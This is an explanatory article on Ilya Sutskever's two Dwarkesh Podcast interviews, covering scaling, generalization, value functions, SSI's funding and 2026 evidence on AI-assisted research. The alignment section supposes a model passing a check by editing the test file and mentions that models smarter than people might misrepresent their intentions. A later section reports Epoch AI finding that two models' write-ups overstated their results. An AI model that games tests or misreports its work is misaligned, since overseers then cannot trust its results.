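# Ilya Sutskever's two Dwarkesh Podcast interviews on AGI, alignment and the end of scaling

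## Sutskever, the two interviews and the ideas they assume

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist and one of the founders of modern deep learning, the branch of AI that trains large neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units that learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. He now runs Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI), a start-up whose one declared aim is to build a safe AI well beyond human ability.

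Sutskever has given two long interviews to Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who questions AI researchers in technical detail. The first came out in March 2023, while Sutskever was at OpenAI, and the second in November 2025, when he was running SSI. SSI has disclosed very little about its research, so the second interview is among the best public evidence of what the company is trying to do.

### Why researchers listen to him

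In 2012 Sutskever, then finishing a doctorate at the University of Toronto, built AlexNet, a neural network that recognized objects in photographs, with Alex Krizhevsky and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton. It won that year's ImageNet contest by a wide margin, running on two graphics processors (GPUs), chips that Nvidia sold mainly for video games. Researchers had known for decades about neural networks and about backpropagation, the standard procedure for working out how to change each connection to reduce the error. The three men showed that a big enough network, with enough labeled pictures, would beat methods that specialists had designed by hand. When Patel asked in 2023 whether this had been a new idea or a matter of understanding, Sutskever said, "It was a new understanding of very old things."

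He then joined Google, where he worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, which lets a network read one sentence and produce another, such as its translation. At the end of 2015 he left to co-found OpenAI as its chief scientist. There he worked on the GPT models, the language models that ChatGPT was built on. Stanford eCorner, in *Inside OpenAI [Entire Talk]* (2023), introduced him as the leader of OpenAI's research and one of the architects of those models. He also led early research toward reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of these, o1, after he left.

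AlexNet and the GPT models did much to persuade the field that larger networks, with more data and computing power, perform better. Sutskever's later doubts about this approach drew so much notice because he had helped make the case for it. His record does not make his forecasts right, though, and he has been fairly frank about this. He told Patel that without him, Hinton and a few other pioneers, deep learning might have arrived perhaps a year later. He also recalled making aggressive predictions in OpenAI's early days that he may have believed "only 50% on the inside". By 2025 he also had a stake in the matter, since investors had put billions of dollars into SSI on the premise that it has a better technical approach than its larger rivals.

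### The two interviews

The first interview, *Ilya Sutskever (OpenAI Chief Scientist)*, appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast on March 27, 2023 and runs about 47 minutes. Patel recorded it at OpenAI's offices in San Francisco. OpenAI had released GPT-4 two weeks before the episode came out, but neither man mentions it, so they may have recorded the conversation earlier. The subtitle in an older Dwarkesh Podcast listing is a list of topics, "Building AGI, Alignment, Future Models, Spies, Microsoft, Taiwan, & Enlightenment". The present subtitle, "Why next-token prediction could surpass human intelligence", states one claim from the interview.

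That claim takes up only a few minutes. Patel asks how long it will be until AGI (roughly, an AI as capable as a person), what might come after current models, whether training data will run out, how to align systems smarter than people, and how people would live once such systems exist. He also asks about foreign governments stealing models, what it costs to run them, how Google's chips compare with Nvidia's, and how a disaster in Taiwan would affect the supply of computing power. The questions come quickly, and many of the answers are a sentence or two long. Sutskever won't say how many years away AGI is. One reason he gives is that optimistic people who work on a technology tend to underestimate how long it will take.

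Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, subtitled "We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research", followed on November 25, 2025. It lasts 96 minutes and covers fewer subjects. It opens with the puzzle of why models do very well on hard tests yet have had much less economic effect than their scores would suggest. The two men then discuss the role of emotions in human decisions, what companies should be scaling, why people learn so much more than models from so little data, SSI's plans, alignment, and what makes for good taste in research. Sutskever thinks aloud for long stretches and says more than once that he is speculating. He describes the problem with current models in some detail but says very little about how to solve it. When they reach the most important technical question, how to make a machine learn the way a person does, he declines to go on, saying that he has "a lot of opinions"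 but that circumstances make them hard to discuss.

### What happened in between

Later in 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, with Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike in charge. Its task was to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

On November 17 of that year OpenAI's board, which included Sutskever, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever had written a long memo accusing Altman of lying and stirring up division among the executives, and he voted for the removal. Within days he said he regretted his part and signed a staff letter calling on the board to resign. Altman returned within a week, and Sutskever left the board. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) describes the quarrel as ideological, with Sutskever wanting slower and safer development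 and Altman wanting a profit-making company. The memo, however, was largely about Altman's conduct. The two accounts are compatible, and it is hard to tell from outside how much weight each deserves.

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024. Leike announced his resignation hours later and said he had lost trust in the leadership over safety. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike strongly criticized that decision, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever announces new startup to tackle safe superintelligence*.

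The new company followed on June 19. Hetzner (2024) reported in Fortune that Sutskever's co-founders were Daniel Gross, a former AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"*, the founders promised to keep safety work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures". SSI would take a "straight shot" at superintelligence, without releasing lesser products first.

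Investors gave SSI $1 billion in September 2024, at a valuation of about $5 billion. In the spring of 2025, when the company had about 20 employees and no revenue, they added $2 billion at a valuation of about $32 billion. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the same $3 billion total and adds that little else is known about SSI. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) reported that SSI made a deal with Nvidia for computing power in July 2026.

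In the first half of 2025 Meta, the owner of Facebook, tried to buy SSI. Gross, who was then SSI's chief executive, left for Meta, and Sutskever took over his post in July. Patel asked Sutskever whether it was odd for the chief executive to leave if SSI was making breakthroughs. Sutskever replied that Meta made its offer while SSI was raising money at a $32 billion valuation, and that he said no but his co-founder "in some sense said yes". He said the move gave Gross a lot of near-term liquidity, meaning money he could use at once, unlike a stake in a private company, which is hard to sell. He added that nobody else from SSI went to Meta.

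This explanation is plausible, since a large offer can tempt a founder whether or not the research is going well, and Gross spoke hopefully of SSI's future as he left. But Sutskever is not a neutral witness, and he does not address the research, which Patel had asked about. Elsewhere in the interview he says that SSI made "quite good progress" over the previous year, but he gives no details that an outsider could check.

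### How companies build a language model

Both interviews require some technical background. A language model is a neural network that does next-token prediction. It reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Given "She put the kettle on and made a cup of", a good model puts most of the probability on "tea", some on "coffee" and almost none on "gravel". Training slightly changes the network's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its connections, to make the token that actually came next in the text more likely. To write an answer, the model picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again.

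Pre-training is this same exercise on a very large body of text, including web pages, books and computer code. The model picks up skills that no engineer set out to teach. For example, if the text contains many worked sums, a network could memorize that "42" comes after "17 + 25 =", but there are too many possible sums to memorize them all. It makes fewer errors if it learns something that functions like addition. Sutskever told Patel that one strength of pre-training is that nobody has to think hard about which data to use, because the answer is all of it. He described the data as "the whole world as projected by people onto text".

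A model that has only been pre-trained continues text plausibly, which is often not what a user wants. The usual next stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries tasks, something scores its attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely. For example, the model might write fifty versions of a program that sorts a list of names. An automatic test runs each version, and training favors the steps that led to the ones that passed. In the simple form of RL that Sutskever outlines in the second interview, a model may take thousands of steps before it proposes a solution, and the single grade at the end is the training signal for every step.

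The score can come from human judgment instead of an automatic test. In 2023 the best-known variety of RL was reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge a sample of the model's answers, and these judgments train a reward function, a second program that learns to score answers as the people would. The reward function then does the scoring by itself. So Sutskever could tell Patel in 2023 that AI already generated most of the data in RL and that people were needed mainly to train the reward function. By 2025 much of the effort had gone into tasks that a computer can check, such as math and programming. Sutskever had heard that every company had teams that only produced new training tasks of this kind.

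Developers measure the result with evals, or benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do. An eval might consist of 500 competition math problems with known answers, and a model that solves 450 of them scores 90%. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, which makes models easy to compare. But the scores are direct evidence only of how well a model solves the kind of problem in the test. A model with a high score may not be good at a mathematician's or a programmer's daily work.

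### AGI and alignment

AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. Sutskever uses the term but is wary of it. In 2023 he told Patel that it was ambiguous and that the average college undergraduate is an AGI. In the second interview he said that "a human being is not an AGI", which seems to contradict his earlier remark.

His account of the term's history helps explain the difference. "General" AI, he said, was a reaction to "narrow" AI, such as the chess programs that could beat Garry Kasparov but do nothing else. People wanted an AI that "can just do all the things". A person falls short of that standard, having a foundation of skills but lacking a huge amount of knowledge, and learning the rest as needed. So the undergraduate counts as an AGI only if the term means being able to learn most kinds of work, rather than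 already being able to do them all. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive can differ just because the forecasters define it differently.

Alignment means making an AI's aims and behavior match what people intend or value. In the sorting program example above, the model might find that it can pass the test by editing the test file. It would then earn full marks for something its developers did not want, though they could find out by looking at the file. In 2023 Sutskever thought that researchers had "a pretty good set of ideas" for aligning the models of the time. He was more worried about models smarter than people, which might be able to misrepresent their intentions, and he warned against underestimating that problem. He also doubted that alignment would ever have a single mathematical definition and expected several, each covering a different aspect.

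### Three disputes

The most publicized dispute is over scaling, the practice of improving models by adding computing power, data and parameters to a known recipe. Sutskever said in 2025 that an age of scaling had run from about 2020 to 2025 and that an age of research was beginning again. Critics can ask whether the recipe has stopped producing worthwhile gains.

The next dispute is about generalization, meaning how well a learner copes with situations that differ from its training. In 2023 Sutskever argued that next-token prediction could let a model surpass human performance. In 2025 he said that models generalize "dramatically worse than people" and called this a very fundamental problem. It is unclear how large the gap is, and whether closing it would require a new principle or just more of the current methods.

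The interviews also cover what kind of superintelligence a company should try to build, what it should care about, and whether it is safer to work on it out of public view or to release weaker systems first so that people can see what is coming.

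## The claim that scaling is giving way to research

Sutskever's view of scaling changed less between the two interviews than their titles suggest. In March 2023, when OpenAI was building ever larger language models, he told Patel that the current paradigm would go "really, really far", but that AGI was "quite likely" to take a somewhat different form. He declined to name the next paradigm but said it would probably combine ideas from the past.

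In 2023, Sutskever expected training data to run out one day. He said there was still plenty, and that developers could go very far on text alone. But by the time the data ran out, they would need ways to improve models without more of it.

He was also careful about scaling laws, the measured relationships between a model's prediction error and its compute, data and size. Patel asked whether to take seriously a paper that estimated how much more scale models would need to be able to reason. Sutskever replied that a scaling law covers only next-word prediction, and that getting from there to reasoning was "a whole separate challenge". He believed the two were linked, but in a complicated way, and said other methods might give more reasoning for the same effort. He said models reasoned quite well when they could "think out loud", and he expected special training to improve this a good deal.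 OpenAI's o1, released 18 months later, worked in roughly this way.

In November 2024, Sutskever told Reuters that "the 2010s were the age of scaling" and that the field was back in an "age of wonder and discovery". *Is deep learning actually hitting a wall*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the remark alongside Reuters' reporting that major labs had run into delays and disappointing results trying to beat GPT-4, which was then nearly two years old. Reuters also reported that Sutskever thought the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued, but it paraphrased him, so it is unclear how strongly he put this.

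In December 2024 Sutskever said at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that pre-training as researchers knew it would "unquestionably end". He argued that computing power keeps growing but data does not, because there is only one internet, and he called data the fossil fuel of AI. He listed possible successors, such as synthetic data (training material that models produce) and using more computing power when a model answers, but did not commit to any. He also showed a graph of brain size against body size on which human ancestors follow a steeper line than other mammals, and took it as a hint that a different kind of scaling is possible.

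### The argument of 2025

In the second interview Sutskever fitted these points into a short history with approximate dates. From 2012 to 2020 researchers tinkered and looked for interesting results. He called the years from 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling, when scaling laws and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, led everyone to do the same thing. He told Patel that the next period is an age of research again, "just with big computers".

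Sutskever says companies loved scaling because it was a low-risk way to invest. A manager who buys more compute and data for a proven recipe knows that the model will get better, whereas researchers told to come up with something new may find nothing. The drawback, in his view, was that everyone pursued the same idea, so the industry now has more companies than ideas.

The recipe also needs data, which he called "very clearly finite". Companies have responded by scaling RL. Sutskever had read on Twitter that they now used more compute on RL than on pre-training, but he was reluctant to call this scaling. A long attempt at a task takes a lot of compute but teaches the model relatively little. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt was, whereas in pre-training every token supplies a correction. He preferred to ask whether the same computers could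 be used more productively. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* goes further and argues that scaling RL is becoming prohibitively expensive.

His last premise is that 100 times more scale would make things different "for sure", but he did not think that "everything would be transformed". He offered no calculation. He based this judgment on his belief that models generalize poorly and that more of the same training won't fix the problem.

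Sutskever's division of AI history into ages of research and scaling is too neat. The early work on reasoning models, which he led, was research done during the "age of scaling". In 2024 he had also called the 2010s the "age of scaling", but he later assigned most of that decade to research. The periods are best read as a description of where companies put their money and attention. Sutskever also conceded that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training with its Gemini models.

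### What 100 times more compute buys

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of many sizes and measured their loss, a number that is high when a model gives low probability to the tokens that actually come next. The loss fell as a power of the compute, with an exponent of about 0.05:

loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Using 100 times the compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.05), or about 0.79, which is a fall of 21%. A loss of 2.0, for example, would fall to about 1.59, and the probability that the model typically gives to the right token would rise from about 14% to about 20%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the compute.

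Scaling may do more than this suggests, because loss is an average over all tokens, and a few of them may matter far more than the rest. Suppose a proof is 500 tokens long and only five of those are hard steps. A model that gives the right token a 10% probability at each hard step will get all five right once in 100,000 tries. At 90%, it will succeed 59% of the time, yet the average loss over the whole proof will have fallen by only about 0.02, roughly 1% of a loss of 2.0. Loss may also fall because a model has become better at predicting formatting or people's names, which few users would notice. So we can't infer from the power law whether 100 times more compute would transform anything, and Sutskever's 2023 caution also applies to his own 2025 claim.

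An older essay, *Will scaling work*, illustrates how far such conversions can go wrong. It is written as a debate, and the character called Skeptic reads the scaling curves as implying that an AI able to write a scientific paper would need 10^35 computing operations and about 100,000 times more data than developers seemed to have. A million chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about three million years to do that much computing. But in November 2026, *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) reported that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture in quantum computing by its third day. Skeptic's estimate assumed that developers would keep scaling the same recipe, but they found shortcuts, including RL and longer reasoning. This gives some support to Sutskever's view that research matters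 more than the curves suggest.

His point about data is stronger. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that developers should increase a model's size and its training text in equal proportion. By that rule, using 100 times more compute requires about ten times more text. A company that has already used most of the good text on the internet cannot get ten times more of it. It can have models write new text or practice on new tasks, but that departs from the old recipe.

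### How much compute a new idea needs

If the field needs new ideas, a small company might find them first. Sutskever argued that research needs some compute, but not necessarily the largest amount. AlexNet used two GPUs. The transformer, the 2017 network design that nearly all language models now use, took between 8 and 64 GPUs, and by his estimate 64 GPUs from that time equal about two of today's. He added that o1's style of reasoning was not especially compute-heavy either. He said that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but lacked the compute to demonstrate them convincingly, whereas there is now enough compute that it is no longer obviously the obstacle.

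Patel answered that the transformer gradually became the standard because people tested it at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel then asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which one was the next transformer and which would fail at larger scale.

Sutskever's reply was mostly about budgets. SSI had raised $3 billion. Its rivals had raised far more, but he said they use much of their compute for inference (running finished models for customers) and also have to pay for sales staff and product features, so the amount left for research is closer to what SSI has. Patel then cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone. Sutskever said it was a question of what you do with the money, and that rivals spread theirs over many more projects.

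The numbers support Patel here. If SSI had spent all of its $3 billion on experiments over three years, it would have had $1 billion a year, against five or six times that at OpenAI. SSI could match the budget of a single OpenAI program only if OpenAI split its research equally among five or six. Perhaps OpenAI does, but SSI could still test fewer ideas at scale. AlexNet and the transformer are also examples picked after the fact, so they don't show how many ideas looked equally good on a few GPUs and then failed on thousands.

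A researcher with less compute has to rely more on judgment. Sutskever described his own judgment as a "top-down belief" about how AI ought to work, which keeps him going when an experiment fails because of a bug. This belief has evidently served him well, though the same conviction could keep a researcher attached to a wrong idea. He also accepted that much more compute helps a company that is trying to build the best system rather than prove an idea.

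### His forecasts and the clarification

In 2023 Patel asked how long AI would be very valuable, on the scale of the airplane, before AGI arrived. Sutskever expected "a good multi-year chunk of time", with the value growing exponentially. In 2025 he thought a system that learns as well as a person, and becomes superhuman as a result, was 5 to 20 years away. The two forecasts are compatible, because the first describes a period of growing value and the second estimates when a particular kind of learner will arrive.

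Sutskever expected the present approach to "go some distance and then peter out". He said it would continue to improve but would not be "it", which nobody yet knew how to build. When Patel asked whether stalling would mean revenues of no more than the low hundreds of billions of dollars, Sutskever said that companies could make "stupendous revenue" even then, but might not make much profit because they would have to work hard to set themselves apart from one another. High revenue therefore wouldn't contradict his forecast.

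Many listeners concluded that scaling was over, and three days after the interview Sutskever posted a correction on X. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he wrote that scaling current technology would keep bringing improvements and that progress would not stall, but that "something important" would still be missing. The Decoder describes this as walking back his comments. That seems fair given his "peter out" remark and his going along with Patel's talk of stalling, but it is less fair to the rest of the interview, where he said that models would continue to improve.

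The correction makes the claim harder to test. Everyone would have noticed if progress had stalled, but a missing ingredient is compatible with years of rapid gains. The claim would fail only if existing methods produced a learner as capable as a person. His range of 5 to 20 years leaves a lot of time before anyone could say that existing methods had not done this.

### How others received it

Some researchers had rejected the idea that scaling had hit a wall before the second interview came out. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals, Sutskever's former colleague at Google, wrote on X that Gemini 3's improvement over its predecessor was as large as his team had ever seen, with "no walls in sight". He credited improvements in both pre-training and post-training. Sutskever may have been thinking of this when he conceded that Google had got more out of pre-training.

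*No, deep learning is probably not hitting a wall*, by the European think tank CFG, answers Sutskever's claims of late 2024. CFG accepts that gains from pre-training may be leveling off, but points out that pre-training is one part of the process and that later training and extra computing at run time were advancing quickly. If computers can check a model's answers automatically, the model can practice against itself, much as Go programs did on their way to superhuman play. All this takes compute, so compute may stay as central as before. CFG quotes Sutskever's remark to Reuters in support: "Scaling the right thing matters more now than ever." The two sides disagree less than the titles imply, since both expect companies to use big computers for something other than plain pre-training. They differ over whether existing methods are enough.

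Long-standing critics felt vindicated, including Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in 2022. Marcus said that the field was coming to accept what he had argued for years. He and Sutskever sound alike on poor generalization, but Marcus has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Sutskever did not suggest this to Patel, and he expects the answer to be a machine learning principle.

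Others objected that Sutskever gains if people believe him. SSI cannot outspend its rivals, so it looks like a better investment if ideas matter more than spending. Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress* compares interviews with the heads of SSI, Microsoft and OpenAI and finds all three men "shaped by the positions they occupy". This is a reason to give little weight to Sutskever's word alone, especially on the 100-times claim, for which he gave no evidence. But self-interest doesn't fully explain his view. He told Patel in 2023 that data would run out and that the paradigm was probably not the final one, when his employer stood to gain from the opposite belief. Altman also had an interest in what he claimed, since he was raising money for larger computers when he posted "there is no wall" in November 2024.

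### What happened in 2026

Progress has not petered out so far. In "Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026", the evaluator METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The estimate agrees with Sutskever's correction on X and is hard to reconcile with the gloomier parts of the interview.

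METR thinks that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. That partly supports Sutskever, since it suggests that more and better research made the difference, rather than bigger computers alone. In 2023 he told Patel that good ideas were the bottleneck in AI research and that neural networks could help supply them. But these models were built with the methods he considers incomplete. If those methods can speed up the search for their own replacement, what they lack matters less.

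Google DeepMind, by contrast, credited more compute and organizational investment when its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Decrypt reported this in "Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet..." (October 2026), adding that the lab saw no significant speed-up in its progress even though AI wrote most of its production code. Of the four findings here, the lab's explanation is the clearest evidence that compute is the bottleneck, but it is only the company's own account, and "organizational investment" could include a good deal of research. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, later said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in "Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases" (November 2026).

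The research group Epoch AI, in "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both models' write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method. Ideas were in short supply in this test, but it covered only one method. A much bigger budget might also have changed the outcome, since a few thousand dollars is tiny next to what a large lab spends on experiments.

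Jaffe and Sherburn's "TasteVal" (October 2026) instead studied the choice of experiments. On eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 decided what to try and what to conclude, while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. It was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best attempt on each task by any of 24 human experts, and that efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. So current methods are improving something close to the research taste people admire in Sutskever, at least on tasks set by someone else.

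The result also makes it harder to treat compute and ideas as rival explanations. For a researcher, needing less than half the compute to reach the same result is much like having more than twice as many computers. A lab with more computers can also test more ideas that turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI's result suggests that inventing a method is still harder for models than choosing experiments well, and Sutskever says the field lacks a new method.

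### Nvidia's investment in SSI

On July 27, 2026, Nvidia and SSI announced an Nvidia investment in SSI and access to Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems, which would increase SSI's compute by "an order of magnitude" (NVIDIA, 2026). In the joint press release, Sutskever said, "We have research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia did not disclose the amount, but Verdict cites a Bloomberg report that the deal was worth $5 billion. SiliconANGLE put SSI's total funding at more than $7 billion, over twice what it had when Sutskever defended its budget to Patel.

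Sutskever's wish for ten times the compute is consistent with his claim that the age of scaling has ended. He told Patel that a company can test an idea on a modest budget but needs a large one to build the best system. His wish also fits Patel's objection, since an idea that has worked only at small scale is still unproven.

The deal is some evidence that the research is promising, because Nvidia invested after getting what the press release calls "rare access" to it. But Nvidia also sells the chips, and Globes expects SSI to pay back the investment by buying them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says* reported in April 2025 that Nvidia was already a backer. Nvidia also announced a similar combination of investment and Vera Rubin systems with Thinking Machines Lab, another AI start-up, so it may be backing several promising customers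 rather than betting specifically on Sutskever's idea.

When the deal was announced, SSI had published no notable model or paper, according to SiliconANGLE. A month later, Globes reported that Gavin Baker, whose fund has invested in SSI, expected its first model within days. SSI does not appear to have released a model since.

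## The claim that models generalize worse than people

Sutskever doubts that scale alone would transform AI because he thinks models generalize much worse than people. He sounded more hopeful in March 2023, when Patel suggested that next-token prediction might only ever match human performance because it trains a model to copy people. Sutskever disagreed. He said you could ask a smart enough network what "a person with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, and it would have a good chance of working out the answer even if no such person exists.

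### What a text predictor could learn

Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. He argued that predicting the next word well requires understanding whatever produced it. Someone's next sentence depends on what that person knows, feels and wants, so a very good predictor must have learned a lot about how minds produce words. It could then combine traits it has only learned separately. For example, a model that has learned how patient people and medical experts write might predict the advice of someone more patient and more expert than any real doctor. Sutskever thought this would work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

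The weak point is that the training text contains nothing by the imaginary doctor, so the model has to generalize beyond its data. Sutskever said in 2025 that models do this badly. That doesn't contradict his 2023 claim, which applied only to a network that was "smart enough". But if his later view is right, prediction alone is less likely to take a model far past the best human writers.

A predictor can also beat the typical writer by removing errors, without adding any wisdom the writers lacked. Suppose 100 people work out 17 × 23, and 70 of them write 391 while the other 30 make various mistakes. A model that has learned these frequencies and always writes the most likely answer will be right every time, while the people were right only 70% of the time.

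Twelve days after the interview came out, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made the related argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that training keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. He imagined a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the two primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model that reads the product first has to factor it to predict what comes next, and factoring can be far harder. Similarly, a writer may spend hours on a passage that the model has to predict on the fly.

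Yudkowsky quoted Sutskever with approval for the idea that learning to predict text means learning to predict the processes that produced it. But Yudkowsky's claim was about how hard the task is, while Sutskever's was about what a trained network could do. A model can fail at a task even if its training strongly rewards success, and Yudkowsky wrote that GPT-4 was still not as smart as a human in many ways.

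Several readers who commented on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* accepted Yudkowsky's conclusion that prediction does not stop at human level but disputed his argument for it. One objection was that he compared near-perfect prediction with ordinary human performance, even though people also face tasks that nobody does perfectly, such as predicting what their own eyes will see next. A later reviewer thought the question had little practical importance by 2024, because developers were adding so many other kinds of training.

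### From unreliability to the puzzle of 2025

In 2023, Patel also asked Sutskever what the reason would be if language models had created little economic value by 2030. Sutskever thought this unlikely, but said the reason would be that the models were unreliable. He compared them to a self-driving Tesla, which looks as if it can do everything but is still far from reliable. If users had to "double-check everything", he said, the models would be worth much less.

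A difference in reliability that is hard to notice in a short demonstration can have a large effect on a long job. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and can't repair its mistakes, it will finish a 100-step job correctly about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed about 90% of the time.

By November 2025 something like this had happened. In *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Patel said that models seemed smarter than their economic impact implied, and Sutskever agreed that this was very confusing. He described asking a model to fix a bug. The model apologizes and fixes it, but introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologizes again and brings back the first one. Sutskever asked how a system that passes such hard evals could do that.

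Sutskever offered two possible explanations. One, which he called whimsical, was that RL makes models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", so they miss basic things. The other was that developers want good eval scores at release, so they inadvertently design RL tasks that resemble the evals. Patel joked that the human researchers were the real reward hackers.

This explanation also requires models to generalize poorly, as Sutskever said they do, because choosing tasks this way does little harm if skill at test problems carries over to ordinary work. He gave no data for either explanation, but researchers could distinguish them. A model should get worse at some simple tasks during RL if RL itself narrows it, and a wider choice of tasks should help if the current choice is to blame.

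Patel said developers could either keep adding tasks until they had covered good judgment as well as contest problems, or find out why learning one thing doesn't improve a model at others. Sutskever answered with an analogy to two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practices for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel guessed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem ever set and then generate more.

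The analogy explains why a high score is weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person. Someone who does well after 100 hours probably brought some general ability, which Sutskever called the "it" factor, to the subject. But the story doesn't show that the other 9,900 hours did any harm. Unlike the first student, a model can put in 10,000 hours on every subject for which somebody can build tasks. If developers can cover most useful work this way, poor generalization will make AI more expensive to build without making it much less useful.

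### Why people learn from so little

Patel said that models need far more data than people do and are also harder to teach. A junior researcher, he said, can pick up a way of thinking from conversation, without anybody designing a graded exercise. Sutskever said that a 15-year-old has seen only a tiny fraction as much data as a model sees in pre-training and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and wouldn't make the mistakes models make.

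Models train on far more language than people hear. A child who hears 20,000 words a day will have heard about 110 million by the age of 15. A model that trains on 10 trillion tokens processes roughly 90,000 times as much. Counting words exaggerates the gap in data, because the child also sees and touches things, but sight and touch would have to supply a lot of data to close it.

One possible reason is that people start with knowledge that evolution has built in. Sutskever accepted this for vision and movement. He recalled that at five he could already recognize cars well enough to drive, despite having spent most of his time at home. So when a teenager learns to drive in ten hours, much of the work may have been done by evolution. He did not think that this could explain everything, and his argument runs roughly as follows:

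1. Where a skill helped our ancestors for millions of years, evolution may have given us a head start in learning it.
2. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that.
3. People nevertheless learn them reliably and from little data.
4. So people probably have a better general method of learning, and not just more built-in knowledge.

The size of the genome gives this some support. Human DNA has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up about 2,000,000 megabytes. Evolution couldn't have encoded much detailed knowledge in so little space, but it could have encoded a good way of learning.

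The second premise is weaker than it looks, because programming is new but draws on older abilities such as planning, language and keeping track of objects. People also designed programming languages and mathematical notation to suit human minds, and teachers have spent centuries finding out which examples work. The third premise fits a gifted student better than the many people who struggle with algebra after years of lessons. Patel pointed out that models already beat the average person at math and coding. Sutskever replied that people are still better at learning them, which is different from how skilled they become.

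Sutskever himself also said that human neurons may do more computing than we think. He called this a possible "blocker" that could make human-like learning harder to build, but still believed that some machine learning principle was missing. This possibility may weaken his argument more than he allowed. If the brain learns from few examples because it does an enormous amount of computing on each one, then bigger computers would be part of the answer, and the comparison with people would be weaker evidence for a new principle.

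### Value functions and emotions

Sutskever's most concrete suggestion was to make more use of value functions, which estimate partway through a task how well it is likely to end. Suppose a chess program thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning, then blunders away a piece, and its estimate drops to 0.2. It can learn from the change at once:

signal = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4

Now suppose the program learns only from the final result. Its opponent may blunder later and lose, and training would then reward every move the program made, including its own blunder. If the estimates are right, this will happen in one out of five such games. Over many games the errors average out. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, ignoring draws, the blunder earns an average of −0.6, while a move that kept the chance of winning at 0.6 would have earned +0.2. The program learns to avoid the blunder either way, but it needs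 many more games without the value function.

Sutskever expected the same idea to help with math and programming. A model might explore an approach for a thousand steps and conclude that it is unpromising. With a value function, it could learn then that it should not have chosen that approach, long before it had a solution to grade.

Patel objected that the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had reported difficulties with value functions. As he recalled it, a model's attempts can go in so many directions that it may be hard to learn which partial attempts are promising. A programmer may also need to pursue a wrong idea for a while before finding the right one. Sutskever said that this showed a "lack of faith in deep learning" and that value functions might be difficult, but deep learning could learn them. This expressed confidence without answering the objection. A failed approach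 to a proof is harder to judge than a lost chess piece, which is nearly always bad, because the failed approach may lead to one that works.

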